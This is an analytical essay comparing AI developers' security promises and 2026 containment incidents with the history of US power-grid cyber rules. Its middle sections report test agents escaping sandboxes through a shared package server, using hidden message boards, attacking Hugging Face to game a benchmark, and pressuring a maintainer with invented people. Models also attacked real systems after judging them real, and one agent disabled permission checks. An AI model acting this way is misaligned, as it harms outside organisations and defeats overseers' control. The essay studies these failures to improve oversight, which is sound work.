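The policy's text mostly supports Habryka on this point. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", an odd place to cover another company's staff. The policy has a separate clause for partners' environments, and its lower security standard, ASL-2, covers suppliers and workforce under different headings. Anthropic also justifies the exclusion in the change log by the small number of "employees" who might be capable of theft. In Anthropic's favor, the footnote divides insiders into two kinds but doesn't define who counts as an insider.

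Karnofsky then shifted his position, explaining that by sophisticated insiders he had meant people authorised to access the weights themselves. He considered cloud staff in scope if they could reach the machines but lacked that authorisation. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said this was not his decision and he did not know all the details. This reading is narrower and more sensible, but it doesn't match the footnote, which refers to access to systems that process weights. Karnofsky acknowledged the mismatch and wrote that, even after asking around, he was not sure why the footnote was worded that way.

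A different exclusion might have served Anthropic better. The standard excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that are "capable of developing" attacks from zero-days. Habryka rejected relying on this exclusion, partly because a cloud company would not need a zero-day to steal from its own data centre. But the exclusion depends on a group's capabilities, not the method it uses, and Google at least could plausibly qualify. His stronger objection is that the list would be hard to keep to about ten if the big technology companies counted. The two Anthropic employees relied on the insider footnote instead.

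The number of people who count as sophisticated insiders depends on how broadly the term is read. Habryka estimated that the broad definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and thought that most of the people the definition covered worked at Anthropic.

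The thread did not settle the separate question of whether the weights were actually safe from cloud staff. One commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed to prevent any Amazon employee from accessing customer data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed Nitro and found no gap in that claim. Habryka replied that attackers with physical access have a long history of defeating hardware protections, and that Anthropic's own paper on the subject calls for protections that most data centres lack. Both could be right, since a system can shut out administrators who log in remotely and still fail against someone who has physical access to the hardware and a few weeks to work on it.

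Nobody outside Anthropic had the authority to choose between the readings. Under another footnote, the company follows the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive where the policy is "unintentionally ambiguous", and aims to clarify the text in the next update. Habryka suggested adding an explicit exception for the big cloud providers, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision, but that the episode had also made him doubt whether so much specific detail belonged in the policy.

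### Version 3

The next update, version 3.0, was a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, does not list the attackers that ASL-3 must stop or define an insider. For models that could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its existing ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls". It may change the specifics as long as the measures stay "equally or more robust".

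This sets a minimum, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether Anthropic still meets it. If the company dropped hourly re-authentication and added a stricter bandwidth cap, two assessors could easily disagree about whether the result was equally robust, particularly if neither knew the old cap.

Anthropic also separated what it will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 2.2 required models that dramatically accelerate AI progress to be protected by a future ASL-4 standard able to stop theft by states. Version 3.4 instead recommends that the industry adopt security against attackers of that class, "roughly in line with" the fourth of RAND's five levels, and Anthropic says it can't unconditionally follow this recommendation alone. The recommendations for that stage are in some ways far stricter than ASL-3, since they would require protection against malicious insiders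 with the highest access, including a company's own chief executive. But under them, developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. This is the closest the new policy comes to answering the question about Google.

The consequences of falling short have softened too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 2.2 provided for deleting the weights as a last resort. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over competitors. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That is a serious argument about whether to pause, but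 it doesn't justify telling readers less about which thieves the company is guarding against.

Anthropic says it no longer specifies controls for future levels in advance because it found such lists "overly rigid." It prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. Under this approach, two experts can disagree about whether an argument is strong, and Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

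### What the Risk Reports add

Much of the detail has moved into Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report must describe the safeguards in place on a given date and how well they work. Anthropic must then either keep to that description or report noteworthy changes. It must also disclose where it has cut material from the public version.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, summarises the second report's coverage of model weights. The ASL-3 protections still target cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage, and still exclude sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks. Anthropic writes that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop these excluded attackers. It names ten controls, among them two-person approval, bandwidth limits, a list of approved programs and hourly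 re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Six of the ten have caveats that Anthropic removed from the public version without showing which six controls they apply to. A missing caveat could be trivial, or it could exempt some of the systems holding the weights from two-person approval.

| | ASL-3 standard, version 2.2 | Version 3.4 and the Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Listed in the policy | Described in the reports |
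| Controls | Categories the company "expected" to use | Ten named controls, six with undisclosed caveats |
| If practice falls short | Restrict deployment and further scaling | Report the change and try to avoid a lasting, significant rise in risk |
| Who can check? | Company leaders; yearly outside review of procedure | The same, plus at least 200 employees who see the full report, and outside reviewers in some cases |

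The new arrangement makes it easier to check whether Anthropic has described its security accurately, but harder to check whether it has kept a promise, because it can change a practice and still comply by reporting the change. A dated statement that a named control was in place is either true or false, and hundreds of employees could object if it were false. A full outside review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold.

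The reports have also disclosed failures that outsiders were unlikely to find. From May 2025, the month Anthropic activated ASL-3, until April 2026, the filters that block dangerous biology requests were off for all traffic from the vendors who supply human feedback. About 50,000 people, vetted only by those vendors, had access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no worrying misuse. The failure involved misuse safeguards, not weight security, but it shows that a company can announce a control in good faith and not notice for eleven months that part of its traffic bypasses it.

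Another incident was a containment failure. On a cluster with very sensitive resources, an AI agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Automated monitoring did not cover any of the agents, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. ASL-3's security standard would not have applied, because nobody was trying to steal anything.

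In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026), initially sceptical of the exercise, came to view it favourably because Anthropic had revealed a good deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming. His approval was conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst.

The public record on the cloud companies has improved a little. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described its supply-chain security only as "inspection and control measures" over third parties. By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) was reporting that vendors hosting its data or infrastructure must run a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. An assessor could check all of these requirements from contracts and certificates, but these checks would not show whether an executive at one of those vendors could take the weights. The August Risk Report lists the spread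 of models across providers of "uneven security maturity" among the reasons theft will become harder to prevent.

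## The 2026 test incidents and what "isolated" had meant

Most of the security promises in the companies' frameworks concern people who might steal a model, but in the worst failures of summer 2026, models under test got into other organisations' computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, all published accounts of such incidents between late July and late August. All three had been measuring hacking ability, with the usual misuse filters switched off so that the results would show what the models could do. OpenAI called its test environment "secure", Anthropic believed that the one it was using had no internet connection, and AISI had deliberately connected its own to the internet.

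### OpenAI's "secure environment"

OpenAI's models were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. In a heading in its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that evaluations like this one "were conducted in a secure environment", but the details beneath it are less reassuring. Each run had its own container, but the containers fetched software from Artifactory, a shared in-house package server that could itself connect to the internet to download packages. Some workloads could also read web pages through another internal service. Network rules were stricter for some workloads than for others, and many workloads logged in to the package server with the same credentials.

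"Isolated from the internet" therefore meant only that a container could not open a direct connection. OpenAI accepted in the report that this is not enough when workloads can reach the internet indirectly through shared services.

The separation between agents was weaker still. The incident's three outside reviewers, from METR and the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents were "meant to be fully isolated from one another". As they understood it, though, the package service was not designed to keep its users apart, and the minimal permissions an agent needed to install software also let it leave messages for others. Agents could therefore start communicating without breaking into anything, but to reach the internet they exploited previously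 unknown flaws in the package service.

Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

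### From the first signs to the October restart

The table below sets OpenAI's dates against the six questions from the first section. "No written answer" means that OpenAI has not published one, though its staff may have had one.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Question at issue | State of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents left notes for each other in the package service, then reached the internet through it. A team at OpenAI saw signs of both | Where is the boundary? | Answered for many tasks (no internet, no contact between agents), not enforced |
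| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents probing the internal network during a cyber evaluation. The run continued | With what consequence? | No written answer |
| 5–7 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service, rebuilt it and restarted the tests | What test? | No written answer; OpenAI lists repairs but no test that the rebuilt service had to pass |
| 8–13 July | Agents regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | Against whom? Which exceptions? | No written answer that treats the model as a skilled attacker; package downloads were a known exception, but OpenAI did not enforce its limits |
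| 19–21 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led staff to the agents. They made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and OpenAI announced it the next day | What is protected? | Answered in part (control of outbound traffic), not enforced for outside systems |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced new controls | Boundary and consequence | Both now in writing |
| 20 September | An agent in training without live internet access reached a public chatbot | Where is the boundary? | Answered, not enforced |
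| Until 1 October | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | What test? | Answered (confirm the repair, then attack the system again), with no published pass mark |

On 27 June, the responders worked out that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Eight days later, when the package service failed and OpenAI opened a security incident, the leaders in charge did not know how significant the agents' communication was, or even that the board existed. They treated the problem as a compromised server and repaired it, which happened to wipe the board. Agents built a new board within about a day of the restart.

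OpenAI had an incident response plan at the time but added a protocol for misbehaving models only afterwards. The staff on call in June therefore seem to have had no written rule for deciding whether an agent that exceeded its permissions was a security incident or just an odd experimental result.

OpenAI discovered partly by luck that it was the source of the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July came from agents interfering with OpenAI's own infrastructure, and this interference was separate from the attack. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken longer to learn that it was the source. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that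 Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI found out.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives another reason for the delay. The company already had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on much of its training and internal coding, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

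The August controls added the missing consequence for alerts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that staff who receive an alert now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and must otherwise pause the run. OpenAI also put the boundary in writing, through network limits it announced at the same time.

The September breach therefore violated a much clearer standard. OpenAI had routed the agent's traffic to a stored, offline copy of the web, but the agent escaped through a gap in the filtering of a supporting network service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.) This assumption was specific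 enough that a single event could disprove it. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a kill switch also failed.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later gave 1 October as the end of the pause. On 23 October the company announced that it had resumed training, now with no live internet access for frontier models, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported. The company also said that after July it had removed many of the connections a model might use to get out, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then set AI agents to attack the environment, and they found that nearly all of these remaining services had flaws that gave some limited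 form of internet access, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws and tightened the network limits. Each of those connections had an ordinary purpose, and an engineer could easily have called the environment "offline" without mentioning them.

The sixth question also covers who checks, and here outsiders depended on OpenAI to tell them what had happened. In June, agents had used a German wiki as another message board. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* cites a post from 19 June in which an agent tracked the administrator's attempts to delete its pages. OpenAI disclosed the episode only in September, and TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reported that the company was then working on a framework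 for disclosing such incidents. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, counted dozens of further incidents that OpenAI had acknowledged since July, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. He also reported that Transluce, an independent research firm, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to questions about it.

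### Anthropic's offline environment that was online

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest dated from April. All six involved a test environment operated by Irregular, an outside company that Anthropic uses for evaluations.

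Anthropic's prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. The claim about internet access was clear but false. The machines had an open connection that neither company knew about, and the models used it.

Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", while Fortune (2026) attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. These accounts imply different failures. If the companies misunderstood each other, they probably had no shared written statement of what the environment had to block. If Irregular misconfigured machines that it knew should be offline, the requirement existed and nobody enforced it. Anthropic hasn't published its instructions to Irregular, so an outsider can't tell which account is more accurate.

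Anthropic wrote that carefully validating every internet path before the evaluations began and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it conceded that it had depended mostly on one safeguard, setting up the environment correctly. The scope of the evaluations was also not written down, because the prompt set no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

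The false statement also affected what the models did, since it gave them a reason to treat real systems as props:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually identified the system as real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
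- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, and then talked itself back into the view that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic cautions against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases, although it notes that the newest model behaved best. It now asks outside testers to tell a model what it should not access, and to avoid telling it what it can't reach. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if someone has left a connection open.

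Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US congressman Ted Lieu's website. Meta's model had also hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured its environment.

### AISI's open connection

AISI had described its own environment accurately. To compare two simulated networks, it ran seven models against them, for 122 runs in all. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies ten runs in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world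 harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

AISI stressed, correctly, that this was "not a case of a model escaping its secure test environment". The sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. But AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and the sandbox did nothing to protect the open-source maintainer. A reader who learns only that the sandbox held could easily misjudge how safe the test was.

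The weak point was the exception. AISI intended it for a narrow purpose but permitted much more, and didn't tell the agents to stay off other people's systems. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved.

AISI also had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the actions began. But staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. OpenAI's staff received their alert on 27 June and stopped the ExploitGym evaluations for good on 19 and 20 July.

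### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI commissioned the METR and Redwood review while it was still conducting its own investigation. On 29 July, OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, and collaboration between agents. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also set the review period, from 26 June to 13 July.

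| The reviewers had | The reviewers did not have |
|---|---|
| Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits | Direct access to data on OpenAI's systems |
| About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning | The ability to query the main model involved |
| More than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board | OpenAI's own report before publication |
| Conversations with nine researchers | A free hand over what to publish |

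OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the review. Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also disclosed that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers affected some of their judgement calls in drafting.

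The agreement excluded the signs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, how far security was compromised, how well the safeguards worked, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. It also left out the questions of whether the incident was part of a broader pattern and how the behaviour had arisen in training. So the reviewers could establish in detail what the agents did, but OpenAI had not asked them whether the environment was secure or why the run continued after 27 June. On those points the public has OpenAI's account. The security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate the key findings in that account, but OpenAI had retained the firm to assist its lawyers.

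The reviewers also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They could not rule out that it had misled them. Under the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter compared the arrangement to an earlier OpenAI inquiry that the commenter considered close to a cover-up. Another agreed that the limits were surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the reviewers back when the data fell short. That is a fair defence of how OpenAI behaved within the agreed scope, but the scope was still narrow.

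Anthropic and AISI have both said they plan to have METR review their incidents. Under the terms Anthropic described, METR would get all the transcripts and could query the models, which is more access than OpenAI allowed. AISI was still working out the scope of its review when it published.

### Would better definitions have helped?

In Anthropic's case, the wording was already precise, and the models did not need to exploit an unknown flaw to get out. Someone needed to check before the first run whether the test machines could reach an outside address, which would have taken minutes. A better definition would have helped mainly by making clear to both companies that one of them had to run this check.

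A narrower exception at AISI would probably have blocked some of the 19 actions, but a list of permitted sites might well have included GitHub, where much of the activity took place. Developers publish software there, including the kind of tools the agents were supposed to download. The rule would have had to let agents download files from GitHub but not post anything there.

There is a serious argument that defining "isolated" would not have helped OpenAI. The company wrote that it "had tested and validated this sandbox", and that agents then chained together flaws nobody had known about. On 9 July its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect to the internet, and the agent got round them only through the package service, whose flaws no definition would have revealed.

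Still, a definition could have made those flaws matter less. If "isolated" had meant having no direct or indirect path to the internet, anyone with a diagram of the network could have seen that the claim was false before any agent ran, because the package service was online. OpenAI would then have had to list the service as an exception and defend it as part of the outer boundary, or take it offline and stock it with fixed copies of software, so that an agent that broke into it still couldn't reach the internet.

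It might have found another route. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and the later tests on logging and authentication services suggest that there were many other ways out. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a container specialist's commentary, argues in general terms that containers do not contain, because of flaws in the kernel they share, and that limited network access tends not to stay limited. A stricter definition would therefore have made escape harder, but by an unknown amount.

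The evidence for a poor response is stronger, and OpenAI largely accepts it. It wrote that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warnings contributed to the incident, and that some of the signals should have led it to act earlier. The staff who saw the warnings in May, June and early July did not need a better definition of isolation to see that something had gone wrong. They seem to have lacked a rule about what to do next, which would answer the sixth question rather than the third.

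*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that some researchers locate the problem in the models and think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Anthropic also attributes its cases partly to the models' motivated reasoning and recklessness. Both are probably right, but AISI concluded that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test the boundary, even though its own agents never tested its sandbox.

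By September, OpenAI had stated in writing that the model could not reach the live internet. Its filtering still had a gap, but the company treated the incident as a breach, stopped the run, and published a report within five days. In May, a team had seen much the same thing, yet agents kept using the package service to communicate and get online for weeks. The comparison is rough because, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had better monitoring and strong reasons to be careful, regardless of what its documents promised.

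## Power grid security rules: when companies chose what counted as critical

AI developers largely decide for themselves which models, machines and tests their security promises cover. American electric utilities had a similar freedom under their first mandatory cyber security rules, which took effect in 2008. Unlike the AI companies' frameworks, these rules had a regulator, auditors and fines behind them, but most of the companies that answered a survey within the first year reported owning nothing the main rules applied to.

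### A filter at the front

The power grid security rules are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes with the industry. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and can order NERC to change them. The first eight became binding through FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), known as Order 706.

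One of the eight, CIP-002, determined what the other seven would apply to:

1. Each utility devised its own method for assessing risk.
2. Using that method, it listed its "critical assets", such as control centres, substations and power plants. An asset was critical if losing it "would affect the reliability or operability" of the high-voltage grid.
3. From that list, it worked out its "critical cyber assets", the computers and networks essential to running the critical assets.
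4. It applied the other seven standards to those computers and networks. They required, among other things, background checks on staff, electronic and physical perimeters, incident reports and recovery plans.

If a utility's list at step 2 was empty, it had nothing to list at step 3 and nothing to protect at step 4. It needed only a documented method and a senior manager's approval of the empty list, and never had to argue that background checks were unnecessary or that its perimeter was good enough. FERC recognised this when it described CIP-002 as a "filter" for the other CIP standards.

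An engineer applying this definition in good faith could easily list no critical assets. Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of any single large component, so few components meet the definition. U.S. Power told FERC that because New England kept spare generating capacity, any generator there could logically assume that none of its plants was critical. If every generator in the region reasoned this way, none of them would protect anything. Generators also had an incentive to list nothing, since naming one critical asset could subject them to seven more standards and the risk of fines.

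Another commenter warned that utilities would list too few assets. FERC shared the concern but saw "no evidence that will be the case" and declined to prescribe a method. It did order NERC to arrange outside review of the lists. NERC had opposed such a review, arguing that audits, readiness reviews and self-certification should be given a chance to work.

### The Assante letter

The evidence came less than fifteen months later. In April 2009, NERC's chief security officer wrote to the industry about a survey in which companies had reported on their own compliance for the second half of 2008. Assante (2009), in *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*, gave these figures:

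| Companies | Share that named at least one critical asset |
|---|---|
| All separate companies that responded | 31% (23% named a critical cyber asset) |
| Owners and operators of power plants | 29% |
| Owners of transmission lines and substations | Under 63% |

The overall figure did not greatly surprise Assante, because most of the smaller companies owned nothing that deserved the highest priority. He was more worried about the power plants and the transmission owners, more than a third of which had named nothing as critical. The survey counted companies, not equipment, so it can't show how much of the grid was unprotected.

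Assante attributed the problem to how people were reasoning and did not accuse anyone of evasion. Engineers were used to asking what would happen if a device failed by chance, but an attacker could take over every device in one or several substations at once, and could misuse the equipment as well as switch it off. Assante suspected that some companies had used an "add in" approach, in which nothing is critical until someone makes a case for it. He suggested they "rule out" assets instead, treating everything as critical until someone shows that it isn't.

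The main difference between the two approaches is that anything nobody has thought about falls outside the rules under "add in" but stays covered under "rule out". Shared services like OpenAI's package server tend to be missed under "add in".

Assante could only ask companies to look again, because the standard still left the decision to them. FERC (2009), in a letter of its own, called the survey results "of significant concern" and pointed to the discretion that the standards gave utilities. (Defence contractors, who for years scored their own security, had a similar freedom.)

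### "Reasonable business judgment"

FERC had already begun to remove some of that discretion. All eight original standards told utilities to interpret and apply them using "reasonable business judgment". NERC's guidance explained the phrase using company law, under which courts generally don't overrule a company's judgement except in extreme circumstances. An auditor who followed that guidance would have had to defer to a utility on whether it had complied.

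In Order 706, FERC told NERC to remove the phrase before audits began. FERC reasoned that the business judgment rule concerns whether managers served their own shareholders, whereas an attack on one utility can affect the entire grid. Several companies objected that they needed flexibility and room to weigh costs. FERC replied that the standards were so general that utilities would have to choose their own solutions anyway, and that cost remained a valid consideration. Utilities could therefore still choose their methods, but their choices were no longer presumed to be sound.

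FERC also struck out the phrase "acceptance of risk", which let a utility skip certain steps if it documented that it accepted the risk. FERC called this an "uncontrolled exception", since the utility would be accepting risk on behalf of everyone connected to it.

It treated a third phrase, "where technically feasible", differently. Some old grid equipment simply can't run modern security software, so FERC kept the exception but had NERC attach conditions. A utility that used it would have to:

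- put other protections in place in the meantime;
- plan how and when to end the exception, or justify keeping it;
- get a senior manager's approval;
- submit the exception to NERC or a regional auditor for approval.

NERC also had to report to FERC each year on how often utilities used the exception and why. This defines the allowed exceptions much better than OpenAI's statement that outbound traffic is restricted "by default", because it specifies who can grant an exception and lets an outsider see how many there are.

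### "Identify, assess, and correct"

The fifth version of NERC's standards introduced a new loose phrase. Under 17 requirements, utilities had to implement their policies in a way that would "identify, assess, and correct" deficiencies. The aim was sensible, since any slip could count as a violation under earlier versions. The energy company NextEra argued that one mistake among thousands of correct actions did not always deserve a formal investigation.

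FERC's *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013), or Order 791, approved the new version but directed NERC to remove or fix the phrase "identify, assess, and correct." FERC objected that the phrase was too unclear to show whether a utility that broke a rule and then corrected the problem had violated anything. The phrase also set no time limit, so a utility might put off looking for problems until just before an audit.

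FERC had asked the industry to explain the phrase, and companies disagreed about whether it created a new duty. FERC took this as further evidence that the wording was vague. The disagreement also shows that the requirement was not checkable.

FERC agreed that auditors should not have to pursue every trivial lapse, but it wanted to put the leniency in the enforcement process and keep the requirement itself clear. It seems right to me to draft rules that define exactly what counts as a breach and leave the enforcer to decide which breaches are worth pursuing. NERC removed the phrase, and FERC approved the result in January 2016.

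### "Direct"

The same decision, FERC's *Revised Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2016), or Order 822, dealt with the word "direct" in NERC's proposed rule for less important systems. Under that proposal, a utility would have to control network traffic only if someone outside the site had "direct" access to the system, or an outside device had a "direct" connection to it.

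An engineer at home might log in to an ordinary computer at a substation and from there open a session on the equipment that controls the power. A diagram in NERC's own guidance seemed to let a utility avoid the security controls by putting an intermediate device or application in between. SPP RE, a regional enforcement body, warned that attackers could use such a device to reach the equipment. It added that some companies thought a security gateway broke the connection, but in its view the gateway did not keep the two sides of the communication separate.

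NERC explained that "direct" was meant to describe access without a security break. FERC accepted this but concluded that any break would then have to be "complete", meaning that it actually stopped the outside device from reaching the system. It ordered NERC to clarify the definition within a year, because the word determined whether the controls applied at all. OpenAI's test containers had the same weakness. (Payment card companies face a related problem when they claim that one network is separate from another.)

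NERC dropped the disputed term from the access rules in the next version of the standard, according to Burns & McDonnell's *Order 843 CIP-003-7*. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves New Protections for Low Impact BES Cyber Systems* (2018) explains that utilities instead had to permit only "necessary" inbound and outbound access. "Necessary" still leaves room for judgement, but an auditor can ask why each permitted connection is needed.

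### Numbers in place of self-selection

NERC dealt with the larger problem of self-chosen lists by no longer letting utilities decide what was critical. Version 4 of the standards set out 17 uniform criteria for critical assets, but version 5 replaced it before it took effect. Version 5 sorts the computer systems that matter to the grid into three categories. Large control centres are "high impact". Other control centres and the more important power plants and transmission facilities are mostly "medium impact". Everything else is "low impact", so a utility can no longer exempt a system by deciding that it isn't critical. This is essentially Assante's "rule out" approach.

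For example, according to the utility Tampa Electric's summary of the criteria in its comments to FERC, a power plant is medium impact if its capacity is at least 1,500 megawatts or if the organisations that plan the grid designate it. Otherwise it is low impact. Two auditors with the plant's capacity records should agree on whether it meets the capacity threshold, and the owner's opinion of its importance doesn't affect the rating.

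### Below the line

A threshold is easy to check partly because it ignores most of what makes a system important. NERC's thresholds mostly use size and voltage, which are poor guides to how exposed a computer is. SPP RE complained that some control centres could be rated low even though they shared networks with more important ones. The transmission company ITC objected that "blackstart" units, which help restart the grid after a total blackout, were also rated low. ITC said they had been placed there for fear that owners would withdraw them from the market if compliance cost too much. FERC left both classifications unchanged but said it might revisit them.

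At first, Version 5 required only written policies on four topics for low-impact systems, and expressly did not require an inventory of those systems. Without an inventory, an auditor would struggle to tell whether a utility had left anything out. FERC objected that there were no objective criteria for judging the policies, and ordered NERC to develop some.

The 1,500-megawatt line also encourages people to look at one site at a time. Four plants of 400 megawatts each are well below it, but an attacker who shut down all four would remove 1,600 megawatts. Assante warned about simultaneous attacks in 2009, and NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022) raised the danger of a coordinated attack again. In March 2026, FERC approved new controls for low-impact systems to reduce that risk. Utilities will have to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect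 malicious traffic to or between sites that have outside connections.

### Years between versions

Precise rules need revising when technology changes or someone finds a gap, and the grid's process is slow.

| Change | Requested | In force |
|---|---|---|
| A check on utilities' own lists, which ended in numeric thresholds | January 2008 | 2016 |
| Removal of "identify, assess, and correct" | November 2013 | July 2016 |
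| A fix for "direct" | January 2016 | January 2020 |
| Standards adapted to virtual machines | July 2024 | April 2028 |

By April 2012, NERC had still not completed the changes that FERC had ordered in 2008, and FERC set a deadline of 31 March 2013. Drafting is only part of the delay. According to NERC's *Consideration of Issues and Directives* (2016), its drafting team had an answer on the word "direct" by October 2016, but the new rule took effect more than three years later. Utilities also reasonably need time to buy and install equipment in substations, but software companies have less reason for such a delay.

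### Effort spent on paperwork

Utilities also have to prove that they comply. In Order 822, FERC estimated how much paperwork the changes would add to the existing burden of version 5. Each of 1,363 companies would need to do 120 hours in the first year and 208 hours in each of the next two, mainly for low-impact systems. Those 208 hours are about five working weeks, and would cost the industry $21.5 million a year. The 313 companies with medium- or high-impact systems would spend another 416 hours each in those later years.

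FERC insisted in 2008 that having the right document was not enough and that auditors should examine its contents. Two regional bodies agreed in principle but worried that, without objective documentation requirements, auditors would judge similar cases differently. I think they identified a real drawback of making requirements checkable, because records are often what assessors can most easily agree on, whether or not they indicate much about security.

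The utility Xcel warned that if auditors could punish a company for departing from any detail of its own security plan, the company would have a reason to write a vaguer plan. AI companies have the same incentive. FERC answered that a plan's details don't have the force of a standard, but that a utility must follow its plan unless it deliberately decides otherwise for a good reason, which it should document for auditors. An AI company could adopt the same rule for its own framework without waiting for a regulator.

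### The rules in 2026

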